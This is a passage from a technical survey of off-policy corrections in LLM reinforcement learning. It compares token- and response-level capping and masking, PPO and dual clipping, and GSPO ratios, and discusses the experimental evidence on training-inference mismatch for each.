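Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured which tokens a fixed cap affects. Let $p$ be the training software's probability of a token, and let $s$ be the training software's odds, $p/(1-p)$, divided by the generation software's odds. The token's mismatch ratio is then exactly

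$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,s$$

where $q$ is the generation software's probability. Suppose the odds differ by a factor of 5. A token with $p = 0.1$ has a ratio of 4.6, and one with $p = 0.9$ has a ratio of 1.4. A cap of 2 cuts the first by more than half and leaves the second alone, although the two engines disagree equally about both. In a mixture-of-experts model, the size of the disagreement hardly depended on $p$, so a fixed cap concentrates its bias on tokens the model considers unlikely.

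Their alternative, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), caps $s$ at 3.3 for tokens with $p$ up to 0.995 and allows larger values when $p$ is higher. The limit of 3.3 amounts to a ratio cap of about 3.1 for the first token and 1.2 for the second. Across 6,000 positions, the gradient bias, measured on the model's output scores, was 0.0064 with CIS and 0.0078 with a fixed cap of 2. Exact ratios have no bias by this measure. However, it only compares token choices after a given text and leaves out the bias of token ratios over whole responses.

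A tight cap can be worse than no correction. With a cap of 1.13, which affected about as many tokens as CIS, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell to 8.9%, compared with 31.0% for uncorrected training and 28.9% before training. P3O, whose cap never exceeds one, did not collapse in the 8-bit experiments described earlier, but it also penalises divergence from the sampler, and those runs used different models. When Yu and colleagues raised small ratios by adding a lower limit to CIS, accuracy fell even further, to 6.0%. Ratios below one accounted for only 0.04% of the variance in the weights of a trained model, so a lower limit adds bias and removes almost no noise.

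### Capping and masking whole responses

Capping token weights does not correct the drift that accumulates over a response. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) turned to response-level corrections after four training runs of a 14-billion-parameter model with tools had collapsed. The runs failed whether the learner took one optimiser step or several on each batch of 1,024 responses. Truncation replaces the response weight $W$ with $\min(W, c)$, while masking keeps $W$ if it is at most $c$ and otherwise drops the response.

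Masking is more biased than truncation. With log-normal weights at 0.5 nats and a threshold of 2, both rules affect the same 12% of responses. Truncation leaves an average weight of 0.81, while masking leaves 0.58 because it drops the responses whose probability has risen most under the learner. Masking is easier to justify when an extreme weight probably comes from a numerical fault, because then even the capped weight would be wrong.

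Both rules also discount long responses. If every token adds 0.001 nats, the average weight under a cap of 2 is 0.81 for responses of 500 tokens and 0.16 for responses of 5,000. Exact weights would average one at both lengths, so the cap gives the longer responses about a fifth of the influence they should have relative to the shorter ones. Li and Liu recommend response-level truncation as balancing bias and variance better than exact weights, but that balance depends heavily on length.

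Masking by the geometric mean of the token ratios avoids part of this problem. The geometric mean measures average drift per token, so a long response doesn't exceed the threshold just because it is long. But the rule still allows extreme response weights. For a 1,000-token response, a geometric mean between 0.99 and 1.01 allows weights from about 0.00004 to 21,000. Opposite errors can also cancel, since one token with a ratio of 100 and another with a ratio of 1/100 leave the mean unchanged.

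In trust region masking, Li and colleagues drop a response if the divergence between the sampler's and the learner's next-token distributions exceeds a threshold at any position. They suggest also limiting the average divergence, which allows a looser threshold for single positions. They compute the divergence over the whole vocabulary, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. When only the sampled tokens' probabilities are available, they recommend using half the squared log ratio for the single-position check.

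The two versions can give different results for the same response. In the earlier example of a rare token that becomes 100 times as likely, the full divergence is only 0.0009 nats, but half the squared log ratio is 10.6 when the sampler draws that token. The threshold is the same at every length, so longer responses have more chances to exceed it. If each position independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding it, the rule removes about 10% of 1,000-token responses and 63% of 10,000-token ones.

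Yu and colleagues compared several of these rules on three mixture-of-experts models, which they trained on grade-school mathematics. They include IcePop, which drops individual tokens whose ratio is outside a fixed range. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks over three seeds:

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
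| Exact token ratios | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Token cap of 2 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Response cap | 32.3% | 36.0% | 69.0% |
| Response mask | 31.2% | 36.1% | 68.7% |
| Token mask (IcePop) | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| CIS | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

CIS had the highest average on every model, but many of the differences are within the variation between seeds. The standard deviation for the token cap on the smallest model was 2.5 points. These results don't establish that a cap of 2 is better than exact token ratios, or that response-level rules are better than token-level ones. They are consistent with the cap sweep by Huang and colleagues, in which no setting was reliable.

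### A baseline without engine mismatch

Measuring how much of the damage from mismatch a correction repairs requires a baseline without mismatch, not just a comparison with other corrections. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides this baseline by removing the mismatch at its source. Its generation software, VeXact, uses the same model code as the training software and fixes the order of every calculation, so the two produce bit-for-bit identical probabilities.

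Engine mismatch alone can ruin a training run. The cleanest test took one optimiser step per batch, which leaves no policy lag. With ordinary generation software and no correction, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until step 280 and then declined. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its reward on a held-out mathematics exam fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training reward reached 0.753 and the exam reward 0.534.

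A second set of experiments used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with several optimiser steps per batch. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. When the training software recomputed the probabilities in the denominator of the ratio, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and was near zero after step 1,665. During the initial decline, the measured divergence between the policies stayed close to that of the VeXact run. Using the sampler's probabilities in the denominator instead avoided the final collapse, but the reward still dropped to about 0.4.

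Rejecting whole responses with too much mismatch brought the reward closer to the baseline, as did combining this rejection with a cap of 2 on token ratios. The combination followed the VeXact run most closely. When rejection was the only correction, it worked better based on engine mismatch alone than on the total ratio, which also includes policy lag.

No run used the cap without rejection, so the experiment doesn't show whether truncation alone would have been enough. The gap between the two corrections doesn't isolate the effect of the cap either, because the capped version applied PPO's clipping only to the policy-lag ratio, while the uncapped version applied it to the total ratio. The rejection threshold, as printed, was also very strict. The rule adds up $r - 1 - \log r$ over all tokens, where $r$ is the mismatch ratio, and rejects the response if the sum exceeds 0.001. A single token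 with a ratio of 1.05 is enough to cause rejection.

### Masking only responses with negative advantages

*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a narrower rule that drops a response only if its advantage is negative and the divergence between the sampler and the learner on that response exceeds a threshold. The divergence is the average of $\log(\mu/\pi)$ over the tokens, so the rule removes poorly scored responses that the learner has become much less likely to write. Liu and colleagues identify this rule as a form of their geometric-mean masking.

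These responses are at the opposite end of the weight distribution from those that a cap affects. If the average log ratio is −0.01 over 1,000 tokens, the exact response weight is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005, so dropping the response hardly changes an average that uses exact weights. With separate token ratios, however, a typical token in the response has a weight of about 0.99, so the mask removes a response that would otherwise count almost in full.

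DeepSeek-AI reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and that mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it. The company found that the mask stabilised some otherwise unstable training. However, the condition on the advantage adds its own bias. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, with advantages of +1, and four are wrong, with advantages of −1. If the mask drops two of the wrong ones, the remaining advantages sum to +2 instead of zero. The update then gains a component that makes the sampler's responses more likely regardless of how they scored.

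*CARM* (2026) tested the condition on Qwen3.5-9B, using its own measure of divergence with a fixed threshold for each task. Masking divergent responses regardless of their advantage scored 75.6% on three years of a mathematics exam, compared with 60.3% when only those with negative advantages were masked. On a programming benchmark, the scores were 50.6% and 42.2%. Correct responses can also be badly out of date, and keeping such responses lowered scores in these runs. Because the measure of divergence was different, the result is stronger evidence against the condition than against DeepSeek-AI's complete rule.

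A program can check the answers in both tasks, so a negative advantage usually marks a real mistake. With a learned preference reward, it may mean only that an acceptable response scored below the group's average, which weakens the argument about learning from mistakes. None of these experiments compares the masking rules on such rewards.

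## Clipping in PPO

Like DeepSeek-AI's mask, PPO's clipping rule depends on the sign of the advantage. Clipping is meant to limit how far one batch can move the learner, not to make importance weights accurate. Training with clipping can therefore be stable even if the weights are unreliable, and it can collapse even if every ratio equals one.

### The clipped objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several optimiser steps on each batch. Repeating the ordinary policy gradient on the same data often led to destructively large updates. Their alternative maximises the average of

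$$L_t = \min\big(r_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the suggested $\epsilon$ of 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose a token has an advantage of +1. The objective rises with the ratio from 1 to 1.2, then stays at 1.2 even if the ratio reaches 1.5. If the ratio falls to 0.5, the objective also falls to 0.5. Because PPO takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, clipping affects the objective only when a large change in the ratio would improve it.

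Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping averaged 0.82 with $\epsilon$ at 0.2, 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. The best KL divergence penalty averaged 0.74. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39. It was negative because training on one task ended far below the random policy, so it does not represent performance on the other six.

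### A correction and a switch

The gradient of the objective for one token is

$$\nabla L_t = m_t\, r_t\, A_t\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $m_t$ is either 1 or 0. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, treat the two factors as separate mechanisms. The ratio $r_t$ corrects for the fact that an older policy chose the token. The factor $m_t$ is a switch that turns the token's gradient off once its probability has moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours.

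Inside the range the switch is always on. Outside it there are four cases:

| Advantage | Ratio | Change in probability so far | Weight on the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above 1.2 | In the favoured direction | 0 |
| Positive | Below 0.8 | Against it | The ratio |
| Negative | Above 1.2 | Against it | The ratio, with no upper limit |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | In the favoured direction | 0 |

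The three-token response from the first section had ratios of 1.20, 0.50 and 1.10. If its advantage is positive, all three tokens contribute to the update. If its advantage is negative, clipping removes the second token from the update because the learner has already halved that token's probability.

After clipping turns off a token's gradient, the token's ratio can still move further outside the clipping range, because updates for other tokens change the same model weights. This is consistent with the heavy-tailed ratios that Cho and Xu measured under PPO.

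### Large ratios with negative advantages

PPO applies no limit in the third row of the table. The rare token in the earlier example becomes 100 times as likely. Its weight is zero if its advantage is +1, but if its advantage is −1, its weight is 100 and it counts as much as 100 ordinary tokens.

The weight of 100 is the exact token ratio, and the update lowers the token's probability, which brings the ratio back towards one. However, the updates have high variance, because most batches contain no such token and a few contain one that dominates the update.

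Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem when they trained an agent for one-on-one matches in the video game Honor of Kings. Their system used hundreds of thousands of processor cores, and its training data came from many versions of the policy, some of them far from the current one. They added a second bound for negative advantages, which they called dual clipping:

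$$L_t = \max\Big(\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),\ c\,A_t\Big), \qquad A_t < 0,\ c > 1$$

When the ratio exceeds $c$, the objective is constant, so its gradient is zero. The verl library sets $c$ to 3. The rare token's weight therefore falls from 100 to 0, not to 3, while a token with a ratio of 2.9 keeps a weight of 2.9. Dual clipping limits the variance but also removes the gradient that would have lowered the rare token's probability.

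### Clipping compared with truncation

Truncated importance sampling and PPO both have a limit on the ratio, and software documentation sometimes calls both of them clipping. They give very different weights:

| Ratio | Truncation at 2 | PPO, positive advantage | PPO, negative advantage | Dual clip at 3, negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
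| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Unlike truncation, PPO's clipping depends on the advantage as well as the ratio. It also removes a clipped token's contribution to the gradient, whereas truncation keeps the token and gives it the weight of the cap. Truncation theory therefore doesn't apply to PPO. In particular, Ionides's bound on the variance requires every weight to stay below the cap, and PPO doesn't cap the weights of tokens with negative advantages.

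The dependence on the advantage also introduces a different bias. Suppose a token has no effect on the reward, so its advantage is +1 or −1 with equal probability. With exact or truncated ratios, the average push on the token's probability is zero because both signs get the same weight. Under PPO, when the ratio is 1.5, only the negative advantage contributes to the update, so the average push is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.5 \times (-1) = -0.75$, which lowers the token's probability. When the ratio is 0.5, only the positive advantage contributes, and the average push of +0.25 raises the probability.

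In both cases, noise in the advantages moves the ratio back towards one. This helps stabilize training by keeping the learner near the older policy without an explicit penalty. But it also makes the clipped update a poorer estimate of the learner's gradient, and a larger batch does not reduce this error.

### Why ratios inside the range do not bound the divergence

PPO computes the ratio only for tokens in the batch. Cho and Xu cite earlier work showing that sampled ratios can all lie inside the clipping range while the KL divergence between the two policies is arbitrarily large or infinite.

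Suppose the learner moves 15% of its probability at some position to a token that the sampler chooses once in a billion attempts, and scales down all the other tokens by the same factor. Each of those other tokens then has a ratio of 0.85, which is inside the clipping range. The batch will almost certainly contain only these tokens, in which case clipping has no effect. Yet the divergence averaged over the learner's choices is 2.7 nats at this position, and it grows without limit as the sampler's probability for the new token approaches zero.

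The average token ratio does reveal this change, because it would be 0.85 instead of one.

If the clipping range held for every token in the vocabulary, not just the sampled ones, it would limit the divergence to about 0.02 nats per position. But over 1,000 tokens that can total 20 nats, far more than the few nats that make response weights unusable. In the earlier example, where every token ratio is 1.045 or 0.955, PPO would never clip a token, yet exact response weights would reduce the effective size of a batch of 1,000-token responses to about 13% of its actual size.

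### What the clipped fraction can signal

Training software often logs the clipped fraction, the share of tokens whose gradient the clip has set to zero and which therefore don't contribute to the update. A steep rise in this fraction over the optimiser steps on one batch suggests that the learning rate is too high or that the system reuses the batch too many times.

The clip fraction is an unreliable measure of drift. It counts ratios of 1.21 and 100 equally when the advantage is positive, and it omits the largest weights, which belong to tokens with negative advantages and ratios above 1.2.

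The share of tokens that PPO drops can fall even as drift increases. Li and colleagues give a formula for this share when the log ratios follow a normal distribution. For positive advantages, the share peaks at 27%, when the divergence is about 0.18 nats per token. Beyond that point, most tokens become less likely under the learner, and fewer have ratios above 1.2. A share of 19% is consistent with a divergence of either 0.03 or 1.1 nats per token, so it isn't enough to distinguish a healthy run from one in which the token ESS has fallen to about a tenth.

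The clipped fraction also depends on which policy is in the ratio's denominator. If that policy is the learner as it was just before training on the batch, every ratio is one at the first optimiser step, so the clipped fraction is zero at that step no matter how old the responses are.

### Heavy-tailed gradients in control tasks

Older research treats clipping as a defence against heavy tails. In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) studied PPO on eight simulated robot tasks. They froze the policy at several stages of training and measured how heavy-tailed the gradients were, mainly with kurtosis, a statistic based on the fourth power of deviations from the mean.

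At the first optimiser step on each batch, where every ratio is one, the gradients became heavier-tailed as training went on. The advantages, especially the negative ones, caused this. The tails grew heavier still over further steps on the same batch. The ratios caused this second increase, and dividing the gradients by them removed it.

These policies draw actions from a normal distribution, and Garg and colleagues point out that even a small increase in its standard deviation gives the ratio a power-law tail. A 10% increase gives a tail index $k$ of about 0.17. This argument does not directly apply to language models, because their ratios have an upper limit.

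They then applied PPO's standard clipping rules to the same gradients. Clipping the ratio and the value function's loss counteracted most of the extra weight that drift had added to the gradients' tails, but it did not change the heavy-tailed advantages. When they also capped the negative advantages, with a threshold tuned for each task, scores improved on five of the eight tasks.

Two training experiments by Garg and colleagues support the view that the heavy tails themselves harm performance. In the first, they removed all clipping and raised the number of passes over each batch from 10 to 20 or 30. The ratios became heavier-tailed and performance fell, although the KL divergence between successive policies stayed within its usual limits. In the second, they replaced clipping with a robust average, which splits the batch into blocks, averages the gradient in each block and takes a kind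 of median of those averages. This method came close to PPO's performance on seven tasks.

Garg and colleagues conclude that PPO's clipping rules mainly offset heavy tails. Their experiments provide good evidence of this for small control policies. However, a robust average also limits the size of an update, so the experiments do not fully distinguish the effect of less noise from that of smaller steps.

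### The policy that anchors the clip

Clipping in PPO can limit how far the trained policy moves from the policy in the ratio's denominator, which need not be the policy that generated the batch.

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.10 under the sampler's model weights, 0.30 under the learner just before the current batch, and 0.33 after two optimiser steps. Its ratio is 1.1 relative to the learner before the batch, where the clip has no effect, but 3.3 relative to the sampler. In the second case, if the advantage is positive, the clip removes the token's gradient, which would otherwise have raised its probability further.

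The stale-sampler runs of Li and colleagues on Countdown include PPO anchored to the learner before each batch, with four optimiser steps per batch. The table gives the 0.6-billion-parameter model's deviation from on-policy training as a multiple of the noise floor, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Optimiser steps per batch | Deviation at step 20 | Deviation at step 40 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
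| Policy gradient without ratios | 1 | 178 | 345 | 0.2% |
| PPO without the clip | 4 | 466 | 534 | 0.0% |
| PPO, anchored to the learner before each batch | 4 | 817 | 699 | 0.0% |
| Token ratios capped at 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| DLC, anchored to the sampler's weights | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 31.7% |

The untrained model scored 8.2% and on-policy training reached 46.5%. Clipping gave no protection when its anchor moved with the learner, because each batch started with ratios of one. The clip could therefore limit only the movement within a batch, and the lag kept growing. Both sets of runs had already collapsed to zero accuracy, so the difference between 699 and 534 does not show that clipping made matters worse.

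On an 8-billion-parameter model, with one run per method, PPO's deviation from on-policy training ended at 1,100 times the noise floor and its accuracy at 20.7%, compared with 3.1 times and 49.6% for DLC. The capped token ratios, which also compare the learner with the sampler, stayed far closer to on-policy training than PPO did, so leaving the lag between sampler and learner out of the ratio is a likely cause of PPO's failure. DLC's result is only indirect evidence for anchoring the clip to the sampler's weights, because DLC also took one optimiser step per batch instead of four, subtracted the sampler's average gradient and could resynchronise the sampler. Li and colleagues did not run ordinary PPO with this anchor.

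The results were different with an 8-bit sampler that had up-to-date weights. PPO finished at 14 times the noise floor, about the same as the policy gradient at 13, while PPO without the clip reached 336. Here the clip cancelled the effect of the three extra optimiser steps, as intended. It did not correct for engine mismatch, because PPO's ratio does not include it.

### Removing the correction or the clip

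Zhang and colleagues tested the switch and the multiplying ratio separately. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown with GRPO, taking two optimiser steps per batch for 300 steps. When they kept the switch but set the ratio to one, training remained stable and the model improved only slightly more slowly. Removing the ratio was also harmless in three variants of GRPO. Training became highly unstable when they removed the switch and kept the ratio.

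One of those variants, Dr. GRPO, was an exception to the second result. Its final reward was 0.74 as designed, 0.71 without the correction and 0.73 without the clip. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. If rewards are 0 or 1 and one response in a group of eight is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division in standard GRPO triples that group's advantages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Dr. GRPO's smaller updates make the clip less necessary, at least over 300 steps.

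Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) independently found in *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* that GRPO reached comparable accuracy on a 4-billion-parameter model when they set all the ratios to one. Training was also smoother, and the model's choices stayed varied for longer. In their ordinary GRPO run, the average ratio over a response was about 1.0004, so the weights had little drift to correct.

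Wang and colleagues argue that importance ratios do harm in GRPO. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so only the ratio makes the tokens' weights in the update differ. In a correct response, a token whose probability has dropped from 0.9 to 0.1 gets a weight of only 1/9, although it arguably needs the most reinforcement. Wang and colleagues therefore invert the ratio for positive advantages. However, importance sampling gives that token a small weight because the learner now rarely samples it, and the policy gradient is an average over the learner's own samples. Inverting the ratio may speed up learning, but the result no longer estimates the learner's policy gradient.

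The clip has no effect when the system takes one optimiser step per batch. Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO this way for 800 steps on Countdown, so the ratio was always exactly one. Training improved at first and then collapsed. A weak penalty on divergence from the initial model did not prevent this, and the reward fell to zero around step 900. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics also degraded late in the run.

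Likelihood-gated policy optimisation (LGPO) replaces the clip and uses no ratios. It drops any response whose average log probability per token is above −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.86, because a fixed change to a probability near one alters the policy more, in KL divergence, than the same change to a moderate probability. LGPO remained stable with one optimiser step per batch. Dropping the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so the benefit does not come simply from using less data. With 16 optimiser steps per batch, LGPO ended with a reward of 0.76 and GRPO with 0.66.

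### Implications for diagnosing weights

These results complicate the explanation that Garg and colleagues give for clipping. In the runs of Zhang and colleagues, removing both the ratio and the clip also made training unstable, and a similar objective collapsed after 120 to 180 steps. Heavy-tailed ratios cannot have caused these failures, because the gradients contained no ratios. At least in these language models, the clip must also help by limiting how far the learner moves. No measure of the importance weights would detect a failure caused by moving too far.

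The one-step runs are an extreme example. Every ratio equals one by construction, so ESS is 100%, the average weight is one and the clipped fraction is zero both before and during the collapse, and these figures provide no information. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the missing limit on updates, but engine mismatch is another possible cause. Their training software would have hidden it by recomputing the denominator of the ratio. In the VeXact experiments described earlier, engine mismatch alone ruined a run with one optimiser step per batch. Ratios against the sampler's probabilities would have shown whether mismatch was growing in the Countdown runs. LGPO's stability suggests that a limit on updates can help in either case.

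Unreliable weights may still be harmful even though ratios were found to be dispensable. Zhang and colleagues show that leaving out the ratio biases each token's gradient by the average of $(1 - r_t)\,A_t\,\nabla \log \pi$, which is small when ratios are near one and grows with drift. Their runs without the correction used few optimiser steps per batch and fresh responses for each batch, which limits drift. In the stale-sampler runs of Li and colleagues, the policy gradient without ratios deviated about 77 times as much as the version with capped ratios. The correction therefore seems to matter most when drift is large, which is also when the weights are least reliable.

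The evidence for removing the ratio comes from models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters and tasks that can be checked automatically. Zhang and colleagues expect LGPO to degrade once a system reuses each batch often enough, and they have not tested much larger models. All the language model experiments in this section use the same advantage for every token in a response. In preference training with a value function, each token has its own advantage, and it is unknown whether the ratio is as easy to remove there.

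## Clipping in GSPO and CISPO

PPO and GRPO apply clipping to each token separately, which can remove that token's gradient from the update. Two methods from 2025 change this rule. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) applies PPO's clip to whole responses, while clipped importance-sampling-weight policy optimisation (CISPO) caps each token's weight and keeps its gradient. Both multiply gradients by a factor that resembles an importance weight. In CISPO this factor is the ordinary token ratio up to the cap, but in GSPO it is so close to one that it corrects almost nothing.

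### GSPO's ratio and gradient

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, define one ratio per response by raising the response weight to the power of one over the response's length:

$$s_i = W_i^{1/T_i} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log r_{i,t}\right)$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. The denominator is normally the policy just before training on the batch, whose probabilities the training software recomputes. For a group of $G$ responses, GSPO maximises

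$$L = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(s_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i,\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)$$

A response stops contributing once its ratio has passed the limit in the direction its advantage favours, as a token does in PPO. Because $\nabla s = s\,\nabla \log s$, the gradient is

$$\nabla L = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} m_i\, s_i\, A_i\, \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \nabla \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

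where $m_i$ is 0 for a clipped response and 1 otherwise. All the tokens in a response have the same weight. The three-token response from the first section, with token ratios of 1.20, 0.50 and 1.10, has a response weight of 0.66 and a GSPO ratio of 0.87. If its advantage is negative, GSPO drops the whole response, while PPO drops only the middle token.

The length appears twice in this gradient, in the exponent of $s_i$ and in the division by $T_i$. GRPO also divides by length. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a later paper with the same lead author as GSPO, tested that division separately, using token ratios and one optimiser step per batch. Training remained stable, but accuracy was lower, which the paper attributes to the bias that the division introduces.

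### Why the ratio is not an importance weight

A 1,000-token response with an importance weight of 148 has a GSPO ratio of 1.005. An exact correction would count it 148 times as much as a response with a weight of one, while GSPO counts it 0.5% more, before dividing by length.

*VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, at a fixed length $T$, such weights are correct for a policy whose response probabilities are proportional to $\mu^{1-1/T}\pi^{1/T}$. TETPO's tempering produces the same kind of intermediate policy, but here the power on $\pi$ is 1/1,000 for a 1,000-token response, compared with 0.42 in the TETPO example. GSPO therefore corrects towards a policy that is almost identical to the sampler, and increasingly so as responses get longer.

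The power also differs between responses in the same batch, because their lengths differ. *ReSPO* (2026) points out that two responses with equal GSPO ratios can have exponentially different true weights. A ratio of 1.002 corresponds to a weight of 1.2 for a 100-token response and about 22,000 for a 5,000-token response.

*Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) argues that taking the geometric mean over segments of a response lowers variance in exchange for a bounded bias. The bound is tight when the log ratios in a segment sum to nearly zero. But the exact weight is then also close to one, so its variance is not a problem. For a long response that has drifted, the bias is large, as when the exact weight is 148 and the geometric mean is 1.005.

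The ESS computed from GSPO ratios stays near its maximum at almost any level of drift. In the log-normal model, if all responses have the same length $T$, the log of the GSPO ratio has variance $v/T^2$. At 5 nats of divergence over 5,000 tokens, the exact weights have an ESS of 0.005%, while the GSPO ratios have an ESS above 99.9999%. Even at 0.35 nats per token, where the token ESS is one half, the GSPO ratios of 1,000-token responses have an ESS of 99.9%.

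Checking whether the average weight is one also fails, because the average of $W^{1/T}$ should be below one whenever there is drift. In the earlier counterexample, a batch missed half of the learner's probability and every weight was 1/2. If those responses had 1,000 tokens each, every GSPO ratio would be 0.9993. An ordinary batch at 1 nat of divergence has an average GSPO ratio of 0.9990, so the batch missing half the probability would look slightly better.

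The logged ratio contains some information about drift. *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) shows that it equals the old policy's perplexity on the response divided by the learner's, so a ratio of 1.005 means the learner's perplexity is about 0.5% lower. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. For responses of equal length, the average of $-\log s$ estimates the KL divergence per token on the sampled text. At 0.35 nats per token, the typical ratio is about 0.70, which is a clear sign of drift even though the ESS is 99.9%.

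### The clip range as a range of response weights

Zheng and colleagues set GSPO's limits to 0.0003 below one and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. Raising GSPO's limits to the power of the length converts them into limits on the response weight. The last two columns of the table are rough estimates of the share of responses that GSPO would clip. They use the log-normal model with the drift that Mao and colleagues measured, and assume that advantages are independent of the weights:

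| Length in tokens | Lowest weight | Highest weight | Clipped, positive advantage | Clipped, negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 39% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 1.5 | 18% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 55 | 0.2% | 70% |

The upper limit is strict for short responses and loose for long ones, because the allowed log weight grows in proportion to length while the spread of the log weights grows only with the square root of length. The lower limit does not loosen with length, because the mean log weight is minus the KL divergence, which also grows in proportion to length. Here the mean falls by about 0.00046 per token, while the lower limit allows a fall of only 0.0003. GSPO would therefore clip more than half of the responses with negative advantages at every length in the table, and the share rises with length. At 1,000 tokens, a response would exceed the upper limit if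 a single token became 1.5 times as likely and nothing else changed. At 10,000 tokens, the limits allow weights that would ruin an exact correction. With PPO's usual upper limit of 1.2, the upper clip would have no effect, since a 1,000-token response would need a weight of about $10^{79}$ to reach it.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that the published range worked poorly for their 8-billion-parameter model. Upper limits of 0.004 and 0.005 worked better, and the choice between them made little difference. A limit of 0.005 allows a weight of about 147 at 1,000 tokens.

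Khatri and colleagues divide by the generation software's probabilities, so their ratio includes engine mismatch, which may be why they needed a wider range. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GSPO could also use these probabilities directly and skip the extra forward pass, because a ratio over the whole response should tolerate differences in precision. Averaging tends to cancel random errors, but not errors in one direction. In the Countdown runs with an 8-bit sampler, the log ratios of a long response summed to about 8.9 nats in magnitude over at most 377 tokens, so its GSPO ratio would be at least 2% away from one, more than 50 times the published limits.

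Other methods limit each token's ratio before averaging. *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (Glazyrina, Kryzhanovskiy and Ischenko, 2026) compares several of them in a common notation, including geometric-mean policy optimisation (GMPO), which clips each token ratio and then takes the geometric mean. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token response with a positive advantage becomes 100 times as likely and the others do not change. The GSPO ratio is 1.0046, so GSPO removes the gradient of all 1,000 tokens, whereas GMPO removes only that of the extreme token. *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* replaces the hard limit with a weight that falls smoothly as a token's ratio moves away from one.

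### GSPO's results against GRPO

Zheng and colleagues used GSPO and GRPO to train a mixture-of-experts model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four optimiser steps per batch. With the same computing budget, GSPO reached a higher training reward than GRPO and higher scores on a mathematics exam and two programming benchmarks. The Qwen team then used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

GSPO clipped a share of tokens about 100 times as large as GRPO did, and adjusting the clipping ranges did not change the order of magnitude of this difference. GSPO learned faster despite using fewer tokens, so Zheng and colleagues conclude that GRPO's token-level gradients must be noisy. But GSPO counts every token of a clipped response as clipped, and its limits lie well within the normal variation of its ratio. Mao and colleagues' measurements correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.03 per token, so an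 ordinary token is very unlikely to reach GRPO's limits of 0.2 and 0.27. GSPO would therefore clip a much larger share of tokens even if GRPO's gradients were not noisy.

Zheng and colleagues make two theoretical arguments against GRPO. The first is that importance sampling relies on averaging many samples, while GRPO has only one from each next-token distribution. However, a weighted estimate from one sample is already unbiased for the choice at that position, and the averaging happens across the batch. Their second argument is that corrections should apply to the same unit as the reward, which is the whole response. This is a good reason to use the response weight $W$, but GSPO uses $W^{1/T}$. They add the exponent for practical reasons, to reduce variance and allow one clipping range for all response lengths.

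The GSPO paper attributes GRPO's instability on mixture-of-experts models to changes in which experts (sub-networks) process a response. After each update to the 48-layer Qwen model, about 10% of the experts used for a given response changed. Token ratios then fluctuated sharply, and GRPO did not converge normally. The team's earlier solution, Routing Replay, records which experts the old policy used and makes the learner use the same ones when computing the ratios. In the comparison, only GRPO needed Routing Replay. Averaging over a response would make GSPO's ratio less sensitive to such fluctuations, which supports this explanation.

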